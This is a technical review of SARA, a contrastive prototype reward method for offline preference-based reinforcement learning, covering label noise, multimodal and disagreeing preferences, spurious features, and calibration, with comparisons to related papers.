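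The results for single datasets are erratic. DPPO's return on the hopper's medium-expert data fell from 108 to 29 at 20% label errors, then rose to 55 at 40%. Preference Transformer scored 74 on the hopper replay data with the original labels and 86 with a tenth of them flipped. Extra errors are unlikely to help a method that much, so differences of this size must be partly luck. At 40% errors, SARA also fell from 85 to 66 on the hopper replay data, and on one of the kitchen datasets it came last, with 43 against 46 to 50 for the others.

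The developers checked the overall pattern with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods by size and tests whether the larger ones favour one method more than chance would explain. Six datasets at four error rates gave 24 comparisons with each rival method. SARA won 16 against Preference Transformer and 18 against each of the other two, with average leads of 5.5, 4.9 and 14.9 points and p-values of 0.0065, 0.0016 and 0.0011, respectively.

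These p-values are probably too small. The test assumes independent comparisons, but each dataset appears four times with mostly the same labels. Averaging each dataset's results over the error rates first leaves six comparisons, and the same test then gives p-values of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.06, where 0.03 is the lowest possible with six comparisons. SARA still beats each rival on at least five of the six datasets. The test also leaves out two datasets of a robot hand turning a pen, on which all methods mostly performed alike and the returns varied widely.

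Random flips affect every pair with equal probability, so the errors don't concentrate on any one way of moving. The experiments show that SARA can ignore errors that have no pattern. But people err mostly on close calls, and people with different tastes disagree in the same direction every time.

### What the pooling contributes

The developers' main evidence for pooling is their comparison of SARA with a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to the latents of single segments. On the replay data, SARA kept its lead when they flipped 20% of the labels, scoring 83 against 64 for the hopper and 76 against 57 for the walker. With 40% flipped, the leads shrank to six and three points. On the medium-expert data, the two methods stayed within about four points of each other throughout, and the Bradley-Terry reward was slightly ahead on the hopper with 20% flipped. The developers suggest that it benefited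 from the many expert recordings in that data.

That comparison changes both the pooling and the reward, whereas using sixteen subsets per class instead of two changes only the pooling. With at most 500 preferred segments, this shrank each subset from about 250 segments to about 31. The average return fell, and returns varied much more across runs, which suggests that some runs failed badly while others went well. All these runs used the original human labels, so they show that pooling steadies training on ordinary data, but not how much it protects against added label errors.

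### Preferred segments far from the prototype

The developers' other evidence is the cluster of preferred hopper segments that lies far from $z^*$ and has a low environment reward. Nobody had altered the labels on these segments. Rajaram and colleagues explain that the segments have little in common with most preferred segments, so the loss doesn't pull them towards the prototype.

They read the low reward as a sign of poor labels, but a correct label can also lead to a low reward if both segments of a pair show the hopper falling and the labeller chooses the one that falls later. In either case the chosen segment is bad and deserves a low score, so the consensus seems to serve its purpose on this dataset.

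The developers also suggest, but have not tried, using the map to delete every segment far from both prototypes before training a policy by imitation. This would be more drastic than giving those segments a low reward, because any rare good behaviour among them would be removed from the data altogether.

### Ninety ordinary segments and ten unusual ones

The reward and the filter both rest on the assumption, which the developers don't state, that behaviour unlike most preferred behaviour is worse. The hopper map is consistent with this, but the assumption can't hold everywhere.

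Suppose the preferred set contains 90 ordinary good segments with the latent $(1, 0)$ and 10 unusual ones at right angles to them, at $(0, 1)$. Their mean is $(0.9, 0.1)$, with length 0.906. If the prototype points the same way, an unusual segment scores

$$\frac{0.1}{0.906} = 0.11,$$

and an ordinary one scores 0.99. The calculation uses only positions and numbers. If the ten are mislabelled, 0.11 is about right or even generous, and if they show a rare good mode, it is badly wrong.

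The full set of comparisons contains more information than this. Imagine 100 pairs in each case. In the case of mislabelling, every pair sets an ordinary good segment against a bad one, and ten labels are wrong, so the bad behaviour also makes up 90 of the 100 losers. In the case of a rare good mode, 90 ordinary segments and ten unusual ones all beat some third behaviour, whose latent is at right angles to both. The unusual behaviour then fares as follows:

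| Measure | Mislabelled bad behaviour | Rare good mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine to $z^*$ | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Cosine to $z^*$ minus cosine to $z_n^*$ | −0.88 | 0.11 |
| Highest cosine to any preferred segment | 1 | 1 |
| Share of comparisons won | 10% | 100% |

The share of comparisons won separates the two cases completely. A Bradley-Terry model can use this share if it represents the unusual segments as similar instead of memorising each one. Subtracting the cosine to the non-preferred prototype also separates the cases, but the rare good mode still scores far below the ordinary one. Without that term, as in SARA's simplified reward, the rare good mode scores only 0.11 higher than a behaviour that lost every comparison.

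The example holds the latents fixed, but a trained encoder might move mislabelled segments towards the non-preferred side and leave the rare mode where it is. SARA's loss would do little to cause this, because with plain averages and the usual temperature of 0.1, the loss is already below 0.001 in both cases.

When people disagree, even the share of comparisons won doesn't distinguish a behaviour that a minority likes from a bad one with labelling errors. If one labeller in ten likes an unusual gait and the other nine reject it, the gait wins 10% of its comparisons, as does a bad gait when 10% of the labels are wrong. Rajaram and colleagues put realistic error rates between 5% and 38%, and cite as evidence that labellers disagree with each other about 25% of the time, but two people can disagree without either making a mistake.

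No experiment on SARA includes a kind of good behaviour known to be rare. Each task had a single preference criterion, which the labellers were given in advance, and all the added errors were random. A direct test would sort good recordings by gait, make one gait rare in the preferred set, and compare its score with the score of an equal number of bad segments mislabelled as preferred.

### A prototype for each mode

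For tasks with several criteria, SARA's developers propose training on more classes, such as preferred-fast, preferred-slow and non-preferred. Someone would have to supply these labels, and the developers note that suitable datasets don't exist yet.

The reward would have to change as well. With three classes, the contrastive loss is lowest when their latents form an equilateral triangle, and the cosine between any two of them is then −0.5. A reward for closeness to preferred-fast would score good slow walking at −0.5, the same as bad walking. To accept both, it could take the best match among the preferred prototypes,

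$$r_t = \max_k \cos(z_t, z_k^*).$$

Good fast walking and good slow walking then both score 1. This form also removes the bonus for blends, since the midpoint between two modes at right angles scores 0.71, less than either mode.

If nobody has named the modes, an algorithm can look for clusters. *Infinite Mixture Prototypes for Few-Shot Learning* (Allen, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2019) does this to recognise images from a few examples. The method starts with one mean per class and goes through the examples in turn, adding a new cluster whenever an example is further than a threshold from every existing cluster of its class. It then shares the examples out among the clusters according to closeness, recomputes the means, and gives a new image the class of the nearest cluster.

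Allen and colleagues tested the use of several prototypes per class on handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Given ten characters from each of ten alphabets, the program had to identify which alphabet a further character belonged to. An alphabet is a class with many modes, since its letters may look nothing alike. Accuracy was 65.2% with one prototype per alphabet and 92.0% with several. On ordinary photographs, where one prototype per class already fits fairly well, accuracy rose only from 67.2% to 68.1%.

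Another of their experiments is relevant to SARA, which has to score recordings that differ from its labelled segments. They trained on 40% of the characters in each alphabet and tested on the rest. With single prototypes, accuracy fell from 92.4% on the training characters to 77.7% on new characters from the same alphabets. Training had evidently gathered each alphabet's training characters around one point, but not its new ones. With several prototypes, accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 94.9%.

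At the extreme, a nearest-neighbour method keeps every example as its own prototype. Allen and colleagues found that this worked very well on alphabets (92.4% in a closely matching test), but on photographs with five examples per class it scored 59.4%, against 66.1% for single prototypes. Averaging evidently helped where individual examples represented their class poorly.

As a reward, either approach would score both the rare good mode and mislabelled segments at 1. A single wrong label can be enough to give the policy full reward for a bad behaviour, if the segment lies beyond the threshold and so starts a cluster. Requiring at least 20 segments per cluster would restore some protection, but it would also exclude a good mode with ten examples. Allen and colleagues report that clustering rules which favour large clusters lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points. However, the labels in their benchmarks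 are far more reliable than human preferences, so these results don't show how much small clusters would harm a reward.

Using several prototypes also leaves fewer examples for each one. If 100 preferred segments fall into five equal clusters, each prototype summarises 20 segments. SARA became less stable when its training subsets shrank to about 31, which suggests that groups this small could cause problems. *Mixture-based Feature Space Learning for Few-shot Image Classification* (2020) refines the cluster vectors together with the encoder during training, but each vector still needs enough examples.

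### Matching steps instead of averaging them

Optimal transport avoids averaging by finding the way to move one collection of points onto another with the least total distance. A reward function could treat the steps of a segment as points, match them to the steps of a preferred segment, and give a higher reward when the total distance is smaller.

The toy example of passing an obstacle again encodes a step on the left as $(1, 0)$ and a step on the right as $(0, 1)$. Suppose the distance between two steps is 1 minus the cosine of their encodings. A segment that passes on the left then matches a preferred left pass at distance 0. A segment that switches sides halfway has to move half its steps to match either pure pass, which gives an average distance of 0.5 over all its steps. Under SARA's average over time, the switching segment would receive the highest score.

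The benefit depends on matching against one preferred segment at a time. If the steps of all preferred segments are pooled, half of them from left passes and half from right, the switching segment has a distance of 0 from the pool and a pure left pass has a distance of 0.5. Using the smallest distance to any individual segment avoids this, but then one mislabelled segment is again enough to earn a bad behaviour full reward. This method also requires comparing every new segment with every preferred one.

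Transport has been used with preferences before. Rajaram and colleagues mention PEARL, a 2024 method that uses it to transfer preferences from one task to another if both have the same kinds of states and actions.

### When people disagree

The methods so far look for modes in behaviour. Others look for differences between labellers, which could separate a minority taste from a mistake.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the labeller's identity, a lapse of attention and a change of criterion, and the same equations describe them all. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of random pairs, a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their average probability of beating the other options. This is equivalent to the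 Borda count, a voting rule that doesn't directly account for how much people care.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions and could mention Pell Grants, US government grants for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of value because the advice bores them, and the other 20% gain 20 units. Users gain 3.2 units on average, but four labels in five favour the response without the advice, so the model learns to leave it out. They also prove that no algorithm that receives only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value.

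Their remedy is to predict a distribution of values for each option, for example a mean and a variance, so that a wide spread reveals disagreement. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers, half labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in value for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for both together. The method thus detected the mixture without data on which criterion applied to which pair. It also requires no information about labellers, but it can't distinguish different tastes from mistakes as the cause of a wide spread.

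Ranking answers by the pessimistic end of the distribution made the model safer. It reduced how often one version preferred harmful answers to safe ones, from 32% to 13% of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. That version's accuracy in judging helpfulness stayed at 66%. A similar rule for a walking robot would mark down any gait that only some people like, which would be less welcome.

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer a latent vector $z$ for each user. An encoder takes several of the user's comparisons and returns a probability distribution over $z$, and the reward $r(s, z)$ depends on both the state $s$ and $z$. Training fits a Bradley-Terry model with $z$ as an extra input and keeps the distributions close to a shared prior. A policy that also takes $z$ as input can then serve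 different users.

Some of their experiments resemble SARA's setting in that they use recorded data and train policies with IQL. In a maze, simulated users wanted the robot to go to one of two places. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward averaged these preferences, and the policy went to a wrong place. The policy with user latents did about as well as one trained with the true goals. In another task, users ranked five places to put a bowl, and the ordinary reward followed the majority, which favoured the desk.

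Poddar and colleagues also simulated two users of a chatbot, one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty. User latents predicted their choices with 74.8% accuracy, against 49.8% for the Bradley-Terry model. The gap was wide partly because the researchers had removed every pair on which the users agreed, so a model without information about the user could do little better than chance. With a single user, both methods reached about 77%. User latents were still more accurate when 25% of the answers used to identify the user were wrong, but the advantage disappeared at 50%, where those answers carried no information.

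This approach needs more data. Every user has to label several pairs (between 2 and 16 in these experiments), and the dataset has to record who labelled each pair. The maze experiment used 5,000 sets of comparisons and a similar one with a robot arm used 10,000, whereas SARA uses 100 to 500 pairs.

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, stay closer to a similarity reward. Like the developers of OPPO, they assume that people prefer whichever option lies nearer to an ideal. In PAL each person $i$ has an ideal of their own, which is a weighted average of $K$ shared prototypes,

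$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, p_k,$$

with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. A new user only needs enough comparisons to fit the weights. Chen and colleagues added colour filters to pairs of images to create two groups of users with opposite tastes. PAL then predicted choices with 95.2% accuracy, against 75.4% for a model with one shared preference.

On real comparisons of text summaries, extra prototypes barely improved accuracy: it was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because of how such data are collected, since organisers give labellers strict rules and keep those who agree with them. In a large set of image comparisons, labellers disagreed on only 701 of the 12,487 pairs that more than one of them had judged. The hopper and walker labels also follow written criteria, so they may be equally unsuited to testing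 whether several prototypes help. In PAL's simulations, learning separate tastes from too few comparisons per user did more harm than good.

PAL can also reproduce the blending problem within one person. Someone who is happy for a robot to pass on either side has two ideals, but PAL's weighted average gives them a single ideal between the two. The reward network of Poddar and colleagues avoids this because it can assign high values to both behaviours for the same $z$.

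More recent work on offline preferences addresses inconsistent labels in several ways. *PrefMoE* (2026) replaces the single reward model with several expert networks and a routing mechanism that combines them, on the grounds that labels rarely come from one coherent source. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains an encoder partly on pairs of segments that labellers could not choose between, and one of its losses pulls the two segments of such a pair together. If a labeller can't choose between a good pass on the left and a good pass on the right, this loss would merge the two modes, which is what a single prototype needs. SARA puts both segments of a neutral pair into both sets, which doesn't link them to each other. CLARIFY uses its latents to choose clearer pairs for people to label and learns its reward in the ordinary way. With half of the answers skipped, it had the highest average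 result among the preference-based methods on all nine tasks.

*Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) groups users with similar preferences and, in one version, collects new comparisons where the existing ones are least informative. This requires labels beyond the original dataset, but it may not require many. In the example with 90 ordinary and 10 unusual segments, labelling each of the ten a second time would probably show whether the original labels were mistakes.

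## Features that go with preference only in the dataset

A prototype can be wrong even if every label is correct. Suppose the walker recordings come from an agent that was still learning, and that it leaned forward when using a faster gait it found late in training. Labellers choose the faster segments and ignore the lean. But the agent leans forward in almost every preferred segment, so a reward for resembling these segments may also reward leaning. The lean is then a spurious feature, or cue for short, because it goes with preference in the dataset without being a reason for it.

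A spurious feature differs from label noise because a second labeller might correct the first one's slips but would still choose the same leaning walkers. It also differs from a missing feature, which is a real reason for the preference that the dataset doesn't record. If labellers marked down a grinding sound and the dataset has no audio, an encoder can use only recorded features that tend to accompany the sound. A missing feature therefore makes the encoder more likely to rely on a spurious one.

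*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal definition that splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, and in later use it carries none. This is stricter than the everyday sense. If labellers judge only speed, the lean doesn't meet the definition, because it adds no information about the label once the speed is known. At the start of training, though, an encoder has not learned that speed matters, so it may settle on the lean first. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition, but that the existing ones all describe features that are easy to learn.

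### How a cue gets into the prototype

Describe each segment by two numbers. The first is 1 if the walking is good and −1 if it is bad, and the second is 1 if the walker leans forward and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose 80% of the preferred segments show good walking (the rest are bad but beat something worse) and 95% show the lean. The preferred segments then average 0.6 on the real cause and 0.9 on the cue. If the prototype is this average, a good walker that doesn't lean scores

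$$\frac{1 \times 0.6 + (-1) \times 0.9}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.9^2}} = -0.20,$$

and a bad walker that leans scores +0.20. The order is wrong because the cue is more consistent than the cause among the preferred segments.

Plain averaging keeps whatever the preferred examples share, even if the non-preferred ones share it too. Contrastive training keeps whatever separates the two sets. To see the difference, subtract the cosine to the non-preferred average, as SARA's general reward formula allows. The non-preferred segments average −0.6 on the cause, and the result depends on how many of them lean:

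| Behaviour | Preferred average only | Minus non-preferred, if most of those lean too (0.9) | Minus non-preferred, if few of those lean (−0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, leaning | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.96 |
| Good, upright | −0.20 | 0.78 | −0.39 |
| Bad, leaning | 0.20 | −0.78 | 0.39 |
| Bad, upright | −0.98 | −0.78 | −1.96 |

If the lean is equally common in both sets, the comparison cancels it. Contrastive training should have a similar effect inside SARA's encoder, since a shared feature doesn't help distinguish the sets. CLUE averages expert latents without contrasting them with anything, so it has less protection against shared cues. If the lean is common only among preferred segments, the comparison doesn't help, and contrastive training may even strengthen the cue.

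Preference pairs provide some protection against this. If both segments of every pair start in the same posture, each posture occurs equally often among winners and losers, and SARA keeps that balance when it splits the pairs. The balance is lost if a person instead picks favourites from a pool, which SARA's developers want to try next.

Pooling makes SARA's loss less effective at filtering out weak cues. A cue present in 60% of preferred segments and 40% of non-preferred ones is a poor guide to any single segment. But if it is coded as +1 when present and −1 when absent, its average over a random subset of 250 segments usually falls within 0.1 of +0.2 for preferred segments and of −0.2 for non-preferred ones, so the average tells the subsets apart almost perfectly. If the encoder encoded only this cue and a plain average replaced the second transformer, the loss would be practically at its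 minimum, and the reward would depend entirely on the cue.

An encoder that used only the real cause would reach the same minimum loss as one that relied on the cue, although the cause gives a stronger signal early in training, which probably helps. In subsets of about 31 segments, the cue's average would have the wrong sign roughly one time in eight, so the loss would penalise relying on it. However, SARA's returns were less stable with subsets that small.

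### Shortcuts in contrastive training

Researchers who work on images call it a shortcut when a network relies on an easy feature that works in training but fails elsewhere. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, show that a contrastive loss does not rule this out. They study InfoNCE, which has the same form as SARA's loss but pairs altered copies of one image and contrasts them with other images. An encoder suppresses a feature if the feature's value makes no difference to the distribution of latents. They prove that, for any given feature, some encoders reach the lowest possible loss while suppressing it and others reach it while keeping its values apart. (The proof assumes evenly spread features and an unlimited number of opponents.)

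An encoder with a lower loss can even be worse. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture, then tested how well a simple classifier could read each feature from the latents. Encoders with a lower loss did better on colour but worse on shape and texture. On photographs with handwritten digits pasted over them, a lower loss went with better recognition of the digits and worse recognition of the photographed objects.

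High temperatures helped the encoder capture colour, while low ones helped it capture shape and texture at colour's expense. SARA's temperature of 0.1 is fairly low, but SARA compares four pooled latents instead of single images, so this result may not apply to it.

Robinson and colleagues' remedy, implicit feature modification, makes the task harder along whichever features the encoder already uses. It subtracts a small amount from the similarity between partners and adds the same amount to the similarity with opponents. Training combines this modified loss with the ordinary one. In the earlier example, a SARA latent has a cosine of 0.9 to its partner and 0.5 to both opponents. Shifting each cosine by 0.1 lowers the fraction inside the loss from 96% to 79%, so training continues.

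On the colour, shape and texture images, this improved all three features at every temperature tested. For SARA, it might bring the real cause into the latent alongside the cue, but it would not remove a cue that separates the two sets.

Labels help encoders ignore cues unrelated to the labels. Xue and colleagues also examined encoders trained without labels on images that carried extra random bits. These encoders tended to capture the bits, which identify an image easily, at the expense of its content. The effect was weaker in wider networks, which have larger latents. On one dataset, accuracy in recognising ten classes rose from 34.4% to 76.7% as the width grew from 4 to 128.

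In a similar experiment with 20 broad classes, training without labels gave 52.3% accuracy, training with labels 61.1%, and a mixture of the two losses 63.9%. SARA uses labels, so random variation between recordings should do it little harm. But Xue and colleagues assume that the irrelevant features are independent of the class, so their theory doesn't cover spurious features, which are a problem because they are correlated with the class.

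The closest theory for that case concerns ordinary classifiers. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a task where the correct class depends on whether two inputs agree, but a simpler feature also predicts the class in the training data. During training, the simpler feature competes with the correct one and eventually suppresses it. Good walking also combines several measurements, while a lean is a single measurement, so similar competition is plausible in SARA's encoder, though no one has shown that it occurs there.

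### Accurate reward models that produce bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used simulated robot arms to test what happens when a policy pursues a reward that contains a cue, which image studies don't show. In Reacher, the arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, it brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

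For each task, they added random actions to an expert policy to get recordings of varying quality, and labelled every pair of recordings by the task's true reward. They fitted a Bradley-Terry reward to 52,326 pairs using a small neural network. They then used reinforcement learning to train one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, both with new interaction. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for the policy trained on the true reward.

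| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Average learned reward | Average true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The learned rewards ranked new comparisons from the same source almost perfectly but scored bad policies far above good ones, so a failure to optimise doesn't explain the low success rates. In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. High angular velocity was slightly associated with high reward in the recordings, so the network gave velocity a small positive weight, which produced a large reward when the arm spun fast.

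Tien and colleagues traced this by computing how much the learned reward changes with each input at each step, then checking which inputs varied most along the policy's path. The same calculation would work on SARA's cosine similarity.

In Feeding, the network learned to use the signed distance from the spoon to the mouth instead of the absolute distance. The spoon nearly always approached from the front, so both predicted the labels equally well. But a policy could raise the signed distance further by moving the spoon past the face and behind the head. Deleting irrelevant inputs did not help, because distance to the mouth was a real cause of the preferences.

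Deleting irrelevant inputs did help in Reacher, where eight of the thirteen inputs (the joint angles, angular velocities and target's coordinates) played no part in the true reward. Performance fell almost linearly as the researchers left in more of these distractors.

More data of the same kind helped greatly in Feeding but only a little in Reacher and Itch Scratching. Going from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in Feeding, from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in Itch Scratching. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, the reward learned from the largest dataset correctly ranked the expert policy above the policy trained on that reward. HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives directly. SARA's hopper and walker labels also mainly concern forward progress, so these tasks may be unusually forgiving.

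Wrong labels made the cues more harmful. Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of imperfect labeller: one who chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, one who gave less weight to early steps, one who skipped pairs of bad trajectories, and one who flipped 10% of the labels. Accuracy on new comparisons stayed high, but the policies became much worse. The first labeller got fewer than 3% of the labels wrong. The reward learned from those labels was slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels on the Feeding recordings (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that policies visited (0.164 against 0.130).

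They also tested the effect of a missing feature by hiding from the reward network where the food went. The resulting policy moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% with full information. A policy trained on the true reward, also without the hidden information, succeeded 99% of the time, so the information was necessary for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

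SARA differs from these experiments in two important ways. First, its cosine cannot grow without limit as a cue gets stronger. In the walker example, suppose a bad walker leans three times as far, so that its features are (−1, 3). A linear reward with weights 0.6 and 0.9 gives it 2.1, more than the 1.5 for a good walker with an ordinary lean. The cosine gives it 0.61, below the good walker's 0.98, and never more than 0.83 however far it leans. The bad walker still scores well above a good upright walker, which gets −0.20. Second, SARA usually learns its policy from fixed recordings, which restricts how far the policy can exaggerate a cue.

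If a feature that causes people's preferences nearly always occurs with one that doesn't, neither the dataset's labels nor accuracy on further comparisons from it can show which feature a reward depends on.

### Reward confusion in a grid world

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid tasks with known cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In good recordings, the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, so calm water goes with success, even though the water would also settle if the agent stopped anywhere else. In the other three tasks, the cue is the usual position of the goal, the usual wall for a door or the usual colour of a key. Each of these cues is present in 90% of training episodes but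 becomes unreliable in testing. Bad recordings make up at most a tenth of each dataset, so counterexamples are scarce.

Their remedy, IMPEC (Information-Guided Preference Chain), chooses which recordings people should judge. Its reward model keeps a probability distribution over its own weights. IMPEC picks the recording whose rank would reduce this uncertainty most, asks people to compare it with others until it has a place in an ordered list, and derives further preferences from the order. If A beats B and B beats C, for example, it also trains on A beating C. The ordinary method learns from the same number of human answers about randomly chosen pairs. Reinforcement learning on each learned reward gave these average true returns over five runs:

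| Task | Ordinary method | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid (water) | 12.9 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles (water) | 7.2 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava (water) | 8.7 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| Lava (goal position) | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key (colour) | 10.6 | 11.5 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door (wall) | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

The evidence for IMPEC is modest. In a separate experiment, it failed in 2 of 25 runs, while the ordinary method failed in 6 (p = 0.08). In most tasks, the main difference was how often the reward model settled on the cue, so an average over a few runs can hide complete failures.

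The ordinary method became as consistent as IMPEC when Chen and colleagues gave it 1,500 pairs, which they describe as ten times IMPEC's data. IMPEC began with 150 pairs but used another 150 answers for sorting, so the ordinary method took five times as much human effort. Chen and colleagues also kept the labels fairly clean, and they expect IMPEC to be sensitive to errors because one wrong answer can misplace a recording in the list.

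IMPEC collects new answers about old recordings, which would suit an offline method. SARA keeps only two sets, so it could not use IMPEC's ranking, but it could also choose informative recordings. For example, it could train several encoders from different random starts and ask people about the segments that the encoders score most differently. This works only if the dataset has some segments where the cause of the preference and the cue that usually accompanies it do not appear together.

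### SARA's reaching arm

One experiment in the June 2025 version of the SARA paper comes close to a test for spurious features, although Rajaram and colleagues designed it to show that SARA can teach a style of movement. The preferred recordings all showed the arm moving counterclockwise and included only large, easy targets. The non-preferred recordings came from a policy trained only to reach targets, which went whichever way was shorter, and some of them showed a small, hard target.

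Clockwise movement and the location of the hard target therefore occurred only in non-preferred recordings. Only the clockwise movement was a reason for rejecting them. The two features probably occurred together, because the shortest path to the hard target was clockwise. From the labels alone, an encoder could have learned that the arm should avoid the hard target's location.

The policy nevertheless reached the hard target counterclockwise, whereas without SARA's reward it went clockwise. The encoder must therefore have encoded the direction and generalized it to a target that no preferred recording showed. This is evidence that SARA can pick out the intended feature.

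Reaching the target doesn't show that the encoder ignored its location, because the policy also received the ordinary task reward for getting there. Suppose the task reward is 1 for each step on the target and the similarity reward is 0.5 lower there than elsewhere. Staying on the target still gains a net 0.5 per step, so the policy goes there despite the penalty. The location was also a harder cue to learn, because the encoder did not receive it as an input and could infer it only from the arm's movement.

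Rajaram and colleagues call this a toy experiment. It has one arm, one preferred direction and one new target, and they give no scores or number of runs. They published a map of similarities by label and target location, but an informative comparison would need counterclockwise recordings of the hard target, which neither set seems to contain. The encoder would score these about as highly as counterclockwise movement to easy targets if it ignored location, and much lower if it had absorbed the cue.

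Another experiment gives indirect evidence. Rajaram and colleagues trained an encoder on the hopper's preference data, duplicating the joint angles, velocities and torques of the hopper's one leg to match the walker's two, and then used it to assign rewards to the walker's recordings. The resulting policy did only slightly worse than one based on the walker's own labels. The encoder therefore probably didn't rely on a cue peculiar to the hopper recordings, but it could still have relied on one that both datasets share, since both came from agents that were still learning.

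### Separating the cue from the cause

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses the problem directly by training reward models for written answers on generated counterfactual pairs. The answers in each pair differ mainly in one attribute that should matter, such as correctness. The training data also includes pairs labelled as ties, so that the model learns not to reward irrelevant attributes such as bullet points.

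For the walker, the most useful pairs would prefer a good upright walker to a bad leaning one. The 500 original preferred segments average 0.6 on walking and 0.9 on leaning, which gives the good upright walker a score of −0.20. Adding 75 such pairs makes the two averages equal and raises that score to 0. With 150 pairs, the good upright walker scores +0.20 and the bad leaning walker −0.20, so a moderate number of well-chosen pairs reverses their order.

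Ties would reduce reliance on a spurious cue less in SARA than in a Bradley-Terry model. If a labeller calls a good leaning walker and a good upright one equal, Bradley-Terry training pushes their rewards together and so reduces the weight on the lean. SARA puts both segments into both the preferred and non-preferred sets. If 500 such ties were added to the example in which few non-preferred segments lean, the sets would become more alike, but they would still differ one and a half times as much in the lean as in the walking, so the contrast that trains the encoder would still favour the lean. The preferred average would improve because it would contain many more good walkers. CLARIFY's loss, which pulls the two segments of an undecided pair towards each other, would make better use of these ties.

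Counterfactual trajectories are harder to produce than counterfactual text. A language model can remove bullet points from an answer, but stopping a walker from leaning may also require changing its gait to keep it upright. A simulator can generate new examples, but then the data is no longer limited to fixed recordings. Without a simulator, researchers can only search the dataset for segments that provide the needed contrast, and if there are none, no labelling scheme can supply it.

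Collecting more varied recordings during training is not always enough. Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled ten trajectories from the current policy, labelled preferences among them and between them and the old data, and retrained the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model still classified comparisons accurately, but the policies still performed badly. Penalising policies for leaving the training data did not help either.

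It can also help to give the encoder features that correspond to what people judge. In Itch Scratching, the reward network received all the measurements it needed to recognise scratching (contact, movement since the last contact, and force), but neither a larger network nor more data produced a good policy. When Tien and colleagues added a single input for whether the robot had scratched successfully, performance rose sharply. This suggests that the network had difficulty combining the measurements. A walker's encoder might likewise benefit from inputs for slipping or an abnormal gait, both of which the labelling instructions name. However, someone has to know the relevant features in advance and may leave one out.

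Another option is to pre-train the encoder on other data. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that image models resist shortcuts better if their feature extractors were trained on data without the cue. It also finds that the problem is spread across layers, with earlier layers mostly picking up the cue and later ones mostly losing the real feature. Freezing one of SARA's two transformers would therefore be an unreliable fix. Pre-training on the unlabelled walker recordings would not avoid the cue, because the fast walkers in them also lean.

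Labellers could instead judge similarity directly. A labeller could watch a good leaning walker, a good upright one and a bad leaning one, then say which two belong together, and the encoder could learn to place those two closest. This would correct the distances that SARA's reward depends on, using information that a preferred or non-preferred label doesn't contain. It takes more human effort, and the three segments must still include a walker that is good without leaning.

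## What the similarity score means away from the data

Labels can expose a spurious feature only if some recordings show it apart from the real cause. Behaviour that nobody recorded has no labels at all, yet SARA's encoder still turns it into a latent and gives it a score between −1 and 1. What that score is worth depends on its calibration, meaning its agreement with what it should measure. A reward can be well calibrated in one respect and badly in another:

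- Its ranking is correct if better behaviour scores higher.
- Its scale is correct if gaps between scores match gaps in quality. For a score that is a probability, people should prefer 70% of the segments that score 0.7.
- Its uncertainty is known if the score, or a second number beside it, reveals where there were too few data to judge.

### SARA's probability formula

Rajaram and colleagues motivate their reward with an estimate of the chance that a trajectory with latent $z_t$ is a preferred one:

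$$P(\text{preferred} \mid z_t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\cos(z_t,\, z^*) - \cos(z_t,\, z_n^*)]}}.$$

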